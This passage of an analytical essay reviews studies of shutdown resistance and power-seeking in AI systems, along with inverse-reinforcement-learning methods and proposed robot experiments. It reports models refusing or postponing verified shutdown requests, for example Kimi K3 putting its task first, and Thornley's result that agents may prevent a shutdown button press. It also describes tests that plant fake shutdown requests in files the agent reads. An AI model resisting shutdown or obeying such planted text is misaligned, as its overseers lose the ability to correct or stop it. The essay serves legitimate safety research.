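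That last result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, since a model with that wish should have resisted more when it faced being wiped. A model could still have a weak preference for staying on, like the robot's slight liking for warm places. A clear instruction would outweigh that preference, so it would affect the model's behavior only when the instructions left the choice open.

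Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the original result, because a model facing unclear instructions still has to pursue something, and these models pursued the list of problems. The most likely explanation is that their goal mappings gave more weight to finishing the task they had been given than to allowing a shutdown, which nobody had clearly asked them to do. Grok 4 is harder to explain this way, since it still resisted shutdown two times out of three after the researchers had removed most of the ambiguity.

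Thorstad calls the study limited evidence, partly because it used a single harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. The second reason is persuasive only for the runs with an explicit instruction. Without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time, and real users may not think to give it.

### Requests that a model can check

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues addressed a different ambiguity: whether a shutdown request really comes from the operator. They took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, cut each one short, and inserted a shutdown request in one of six wordings. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models received 63,000 such requests in total.

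On two sets of programming tasks, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests (SWE-bench Verified) and 3.6% of tests (Terminal-Bench 2). They failed to stop in 1.4% of tests on recorded conversations with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

The researchers also ran tests in which the models could not check the request. In another experiment, they planted a fake shutdown request in files or query results that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to ignore it.

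| Model | Failed to stop, no way to check | Failed to stop, signature check available | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

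All the figures are for Terminal-Bench tasks. When the models couldn't check whether a shutdown request was genuine, Fable 5 resisted much more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake requests, so its low rate of resistance reflects a readiness to obey any text that looks like a shutdown request. Fable 5 seems to have doubted where the requests came from, since it always stopped once it could check. The two versions of the test also differed in other ways, because the one with the check named a trusted operator, listed the possible responses and reminded the model that it could check.

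Some models kept working even after a check had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. This happened in about 0.9% of all tests on developer conversations, 0.4% of those on Terminal-Bench and 0.2% of those on SWE-bench. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request but put its task first, postponing shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

A stated reason of this kind is weak evidence about what a model has learned to pursue. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the explanations into categories, and they say the labels don't establish the underlying motive. On SWE-bench, 52% of the responses that failed to comply gave no reason. A single episode also shows only what a model did after one input, and many goal mappings assign the same goal to that input. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the instruction and see whether the model's aim changes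 with it.

Thorstad expected an urgent request with good reasons to succeed more often than an unexplained interruption. The results only partly support this. On the developer conversations, a bare "Stop now, please" failed most often, 2.7% of the time, while a notice that the team had cancelled the task failed 0.3% of the time. But an urgent report that a company's live system was down failed 2.4% of the time, and the models that ignored it usually questioned whether it was genuine.

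These rates are far below the one half or more that the counting argument would give if training had left the outcomes open. But developers fine-tune such models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop, so the models resemble the robot after it has obeyed "dock" in many rooms.

Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the conversation, not goals a model may have picked up in training. They also measured only what models do once a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant.

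### One model at sixteen stages of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning itself makes a model more inclined to seek power. It tests successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions saved during training. The model's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

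One test used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself, or hiding unwanted actions. GPT-4o scored each answer out of 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. The share of instrumental answers was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% in the final model.

These figures correspond to 19, then 35, then 9 of 76 answers. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, when training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the count to 29. The reading of 35, at step 200, was the highest of 13 intermediate readings, which fluctuated between 26 and 35 over the first 450 steps. So the evidence that reinforcement learning caused an increase is weak.

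The later fall, between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, is clearer. Thirteen scenarios went from an instrumental answer to a harmless one, and three went the other way. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last stages.

The agreement between judges is a bigger problem than its average of 69% suggests. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers.

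| Stage | Instrumental answers according to GPT-4o | Answers on which the judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 19 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 29 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 17 |
| Final model | 9 | 9 |

These counts, calculated from the published percentages, are what we would expect if Gemini had found almost no instrumental answers at any stage. The average gap between the two judges' scores also fits this explanation, since it nearly equals GPT-4o's average score at most stages. If so, agreement rose towards the end only because GPT-4o flagged fewer answers, and Gemini's scores confirm neither the rise nor the fall in instrumental answers. Alparslan and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they advise caution about the absolute rates and recommend checking a sample with human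 judges.

If the fall is real, it is some evidence against the idea that training doesn't affect behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Checkable maths problems have little to do with the benchmark's scenarios, such as one about sceptics who might disrupt a climate conference, yet the model's answers to those scenarios changed as it trained. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that later reinforcement learning may have made such answers less likely without removing whatever produces them. The model also only writes about what it would do in each scenario, so a lower rate may reflect a change in what it writes rather than in how it would act.

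## How the predictions could be tested

The experiments on small agents, robots and language models were not designed to test Krakovna and Kramar's prediction, and a direct test is difficult. After seeing what an agent does, an observer can almost always find a reward that makes its behaviour optimal. If the robot drives into the far alcove after "green", a reward vector that gives 1 for that alcove and 0 elsewhere explains the trip, and a vector that rewards only the dock would explain a trip to the dock equally well. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) points out that a vector of zeros explains any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

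The engineers therefore have to write down their prediction before the robot moves, including the words, the layout and how often the robot should avoid the dock. A prediction is also a better test if it is hard to satisfy by accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an agent that earns reward anywhere in a strip of four squares but always aims for the nearer ones. A score for how strongly the behaviour indicates a goal was 18.9 for the actual reward and 35.4 when the method could look for a better-fitting one. The agent does equally well on a reward limited to the nearer squares, but fewer policies do well on it, so the agent's success is stronger evidence of a goal.

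*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) draws rewards uniformly and notes that some policies are optimal for more of them than others. In the wing, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same uniform rewards, the robot goes to the nearest alcove in 43% of draws, the middle one in 33%, the far one in 24% and the dock in 0.03%. A trip to the dock would therefore be strong evidence that the robot's rewards were not drawn this way, while a trip to an alcove would be only weak evidence that they were, since many other explanations predict the same thing.

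### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Researchers mostly use it to learn from demonstrations what a human expert wants, but they can also apply it to a trained robot's behaviour.

Observing one environment leaves many rewards possible. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result that describes all of them. Rewards here depend on the action as well as the state and may be negative, and the agent gets a bonus, weighted by $\lambda$, for varying its choices. Take any such agent's policy $\pi$ and any list of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state. Exactly one reward then makes the policy optimal with $v(s)$ as the value of each state:

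$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The behaviour fixes only the first term. The observer can choose $v$ freely, so a wing with eight states leaves eight numbers open.

Suppose we raise $v$ by 10 for the corridor square before the middle alcove. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for entering the corridor falls by 9 and the reward for leaving it rises by 10, which is worth 9 one step earlier. The changes cancel, so the robot behaves as before. Now suppose the engineers rebuild the wing so that the same exit leads straight to the middle alcove. If that alcove gives 0.5 per step and the nearest one gives 0.2, they are worth 5 and 2 under the original reward (leaving out the bonus for variety). Under the altered reward, the robot still loses 9 at the exit but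 no longer passes through the corridor to gain the 10. The middle alcove is then worth −4, so the robot goes to the nearest one.

Observing the robot in both versions of the wing can therefore reveal more than observing it for longer in one. Rolland and colleagues prove when two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The same reward has to fit both, which gives one equation for each combination of state and action. The unknowns are the two lists $v$, which together hold 16 numbers for the wing. The two versions of the wing are enough if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 15, one less than the number of unknowns.

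These results concern runs that never end. In the wing, where the dock ends the run, the added constant matters, because adding 0.3 to every reward raises the value of the nearest alcove by 3 but the value of the dock by only 0.3. So the engineers need to include layouts where the robot can reach the dock, or they will miss the part of the reward that determines whether the robot shuts down.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify an agent's goal when the world has a variable, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the agent does. If a robot likes sunshine but can't affect it, the preference never shows in its choices. It could show for the first time if the robot were in a building with a sunny room.

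### Choosing what to observe

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets the observer choose the tasks. The reward has one part that stays the same in every task and one that the observer sets. The agent can stay where it is or move to a reference place where the reward is zero. If it stays, its own reward for its current place plus the observer's adjustment is at least zero. The observer then lowers or raises the adjustment and tries again. If the agent's own reward lies between −1 and 1, each task halves the remaining range, so ten tasks reduce it from 2 to about 0.002. The number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of places, because the observer can adjust the reward for every place at once.

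A trained robot may not respond as intended to an added reward, since the reward is not guaranteed to enter its objective. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complex proof works if the observer changes only the environment, for example by moving an alcove. Suppose alcove A gives 0.4 per step and stays one step away, while the engineers move alcove B, which gives 0.5 per step. B is worth more than A at three steps (4.05 against 4) and less at four (3.65 against 4). If the robot chooses B at three steps and A at four, A's reward is between 73% and 81% of B's, provided that the engineers know the discount factor.

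Amin and colleagues also study tasks that the observer can't choose. The learner proposes a policy for each new task, and sees the correct behaviour only if its proposal loses more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of such mistakes is at most a constant times $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, however many tasks follow. The engineers could use this to check whether the robot pursues anything stable after "green", by predicting its choice in one new layout after another. They should eventually stop making large mistakes if it has a fixed objective, but will keep making them if it has none.

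A reward that is nearly right in one environment may not predict behaviour in others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, for agents that vary their choices in a suitable way, that a reward inferred in one environment predicts behaviour in all slightly different environments and under all safety limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. If the possible rewards are unrestricted, behaviour in one environment is never enough to infer the reward this precisely, but limiting them to combinations of a few features can solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly concludes that even a small difference in the discount factor can make the prediction wrong.

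*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers exact transfer unrealistic with finite data and requires only that the loss in a new environment stay below a set margin. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data needed for this. Its method first observes the expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most new information. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert's choices are. Engineers would have to estimate both for a trained network.

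### Inferring a whole goal mapping

These methods infer one objective at a time, so the engineers would have to repeat the work for every word unless the objectives share structure. Belogolovsky and colleagues, whose matrix model links a patient's characteristics to the rewards of treatment, show how to fit the matrix to an expert's behaviour. If $c$ is the context, they look for the matrix $W$ that minimizes

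$$\text{Loss}(W) = \mathbb{E}_c \max_{\pi}\left[c^{\top} W \left(\mu_c^{\pi} - \mu_c^{*}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu_c^{\pi}$ lists the discounted total of each feature that policy $\pi$ accumulates, and $\mu_c^{*}$ is the same list for the expert. The bracket is the reward that the expert misses by not following $\pi$, if $W$ is right. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if the expert's behaviour is optimal in every context under $W$. A matrix of zeros also achieves this, so the fit means little unless the set of allowed matrices excludes it.

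Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the approach on toy problems and on a simulation of sepsis treatment built from real patient data. The approach handled contexts missing from the demonstrations, while directly copying the expert's actions gave worse results.

If the linearity assumption holds, the engineers can use the agent's objectives after a few suitable words to predict its objectives after all the others, and then check those predictions. If each word has a code of three numbers and each place has four features, they need to learn only the 12 entries of the matrix. If each word had a separate objective instead, 100 words would need 400 numbers, and the engineers could learn the 396 numbers for 99 words and still know nothing about the four for the last word.

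Belogolovsky and colleagues know each patient's context, whereas the engineers don't know what code the robot's network uses for "green". If a prediction for a new word fails, they can't tell at first whether they assumed the wrong code, the objectives don't combine linearly, or the robot pursued no objective. They can narrow this down by checking whether a single reward fits the robot's behaviour after that word across several layouts.

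### A robot that chooses at random

A robot with no objective that picks one of the four exits at random avoids the dock three times in four, which is the minimum that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem guarantees with three alcoves. They don't discuss this comparison. The two figures agree whenever each alcove has its own exit, so a test has to vary the number of exits separately from the number of alcoves.

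| Layout, each with one dock | Random robot avoids the dock | Theorem's minimum | Uniform rewards, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three exits to three alcoves, as before | 75% | 75% | 99.97% |
| One exit to a hall that opens onto three alcoves | 50% | 75% | 99.97% |
| Three exits to the same alcove, one step away | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| One alcove 16 steps away, with a door to the dock at every step | 0.002% | 50% | 76% |

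In the last layout, a corridor leads from the entrance to the alcove, and the robot can leave for the dock from the entrance and from each of the 15 squares on the way. The disadvantage of avoiding the dock is that the robot has to wait for its reward and pass up shutdown 16 times. The engineers can't penalize each step instead, because the theorem rules out negative rewards. A robot that always drives straight would also avoid the dock, so the engineers need a second version in which going straight leads to the dock and continuing to the alcove requires a turn.

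The theorem gives a minimum, so a share of 95% doesn't contradict it. A share well below the minimum would mean that one of its assumptions fails for this robot, and the least interesting possibility is that the robot can't find its way. To check this, the engineers can put a red pad in the alcove after the main test and say "red", then do the same at the dock and every other place that matters. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) tests agents on every valid pair of start and goal in a 64-square grid, which makes 4,032 pairs with different start and goal. It treats goals at the edge of the grid as harder to reach, so an average over a few convenient goals could hide places the agent can't reach.

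A robot that acts competently after "red" may not do so after "green". The engineers should also repeat each untrained word with the alcoves in different positions. If the robot always takes the leftmost exit, even when this means a longer trip, a preference for the left explains its choices, but no reward for particular alcoves does.

### Twenty untrained words

The following two test designs are original and untried.

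Suppose the engineers train 100 robots that differ only in their random starting parameters, then test each one in the 16-step corridor with the same 20 untrained words. With uniform rewards, a robot would avoid the dock about 75% of the time. The differences between robots can show whether a robot's objectives after different words are separate, which the average over all robots can't.

If each word has a separately drawn objective, a robot's share of avoided shutdowns has a standard deviation of

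$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{20}} \approx 0.10.$$

About 80% of the robots would avoid the dock after 13 to 17 of the 20 words. If one component shared by all words decides the matter, three quarters of the robots avoid the dock after every word and the rest after none. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.43. Cases in between depend on the correlation $\rho$ between a robot's choices after any two words:

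$$\text{SD}^2 = 0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{20} + \frac{19}{20}\,\rho\right).$$

| Correlation between words | Standard deviation of a robot's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.43 |

With the original wing's layout, the test could not detect shared structure, because uniform rewards make avoidance so likely that more than 99% of robots would avoid the dock after all 20 words even with separate objectives.

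The number of robots also matters more than the number of words. With 100 robots and 20 words there are 2,000 runs, but if the words share one component, the runs provide no more information about the average than 100 runs would. The standard error of the average is then 0.043 instead of 0.010.

If all 100 robots avoid the dock after a given word, that is not strong support for the theorem. If each robot independently had a 75% chance of avoiding the dock, all 100 would do so less than once in a trillion tries. The better explanation would be that the training method favours a particular objective, such as a liking for corridors or a dislike of docks.

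An all-or-nothing result fits both a shared component and an input-blind mapping. To tell these apart, the engineers can return the robot to a training room with a red and a blue pad. An input-blind robot will also ignore the word there, while a robot with a weak shared component will go to the correct pad.

### Accepting shutdown after some words

A second test checks whether a robot that has learned to accept shutdown after some words also accepts it after others. The engineers train robots with ten words, in rooms that each have a dock and a lamp. After five of the words, the lamp sometimes lights during the run and stays lit, and from then on the robot earns reward only by driving to the dock. After the other five words, the lamp never lights. A control group trains with all ten words, and its lamps never light.

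The engineers then light the lamp after the other five words and after untrained ones. The candidate mappings make different predictions for the two tests.

| Mapping | 20 untrained words in the corridor | Lamp lit after one of the other five words, in a training room |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | no preference, since there are no pads | goes to the dock |
| Input-blind | same choice after every word | goes to the dock |
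| Proxy: learned the dock's usual position instead of the dock | depends on the layout | goes to the usual position, whether or not the dock is there |
| Intended plus a shared liking for warm places | goes to the alcove after every word if it is warm | goes to the dock unless a warm place outweighs it |
| Arbitrary table, separate for each word | avoids the dock after about 15 words | ignores the lamp, and goes to the dock at most 1 time in 11 if the room has ten pads |

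The last figure assumes an even draw. If the lamp-trained robots accept shutdown after the other words much more often than the controls do, the arbitrary table is wrong for these robots. The engineers should also run the test in the wing, because a robot might extend its response to the lamp to new words but not to new places. They could also replace the lamp with the reward that Cullen and colleagues used to make agents neutral about how long they run, and apply it after only five of the words.

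Going to the dock once the lamp is lit is only part of accepting shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Given six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the press. The engineers could therefore give the robot a way to disable the lamp before it lights, and record whether it does so after the words that were never paired with the lamp.

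### Choices that power doesn't rank

Some choices are poor tests because the general argument makes no prediction about them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He assumes as little as possible about the agent's goals, mainly that no outcome is more likely than another to have a high value. He proves that if one option allows everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and he also proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict which one the agent is more likely to choose.

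His proof uses a pair of options like the following, with four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected value of ruling one out | Expected value of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
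| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The engineers can't predict the choice without knowing which of the two kinds training tends to produce, so they shouldn't build a layout that depends on it.

Tarsney expects the argument to predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent of the kind he describes would find such power attractive unless its other prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large drawbacks. He thinks the argument may predict little in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky. He also points out that an agent may dislike seeking power as such. If we know nothing about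 the agent, it is equally likely to like seeking power, so the general tendency can survive. A robot that has learned to accept shutdown is different, because we do know something about it.

He leaves open how often an agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and would pay a high price for failure. For the robot we can work this out. Take the layout with a hall and three alcoves, and suppose that the exit to the hall works only one time in five. Otherwise the robot breaks down and gets nothing more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an alcove is worth 9 times its reward to a robot that gets there, and so 1.8 times on average. Under uniform rewards, the probability that the robot prefers the dock is

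$$\int_0^1 \left(\frac{x}{1.8}\right)^3 dx \approx 0.04,$$

so it takes the 80% risk of breaking down 96% of the time. That assumes the dock gives its reward once. If the dock gives it at every step, the robot takes the risk only about 13% of the time. The two conventions differ so much here that even a few dozen robots would show which one describes them better.
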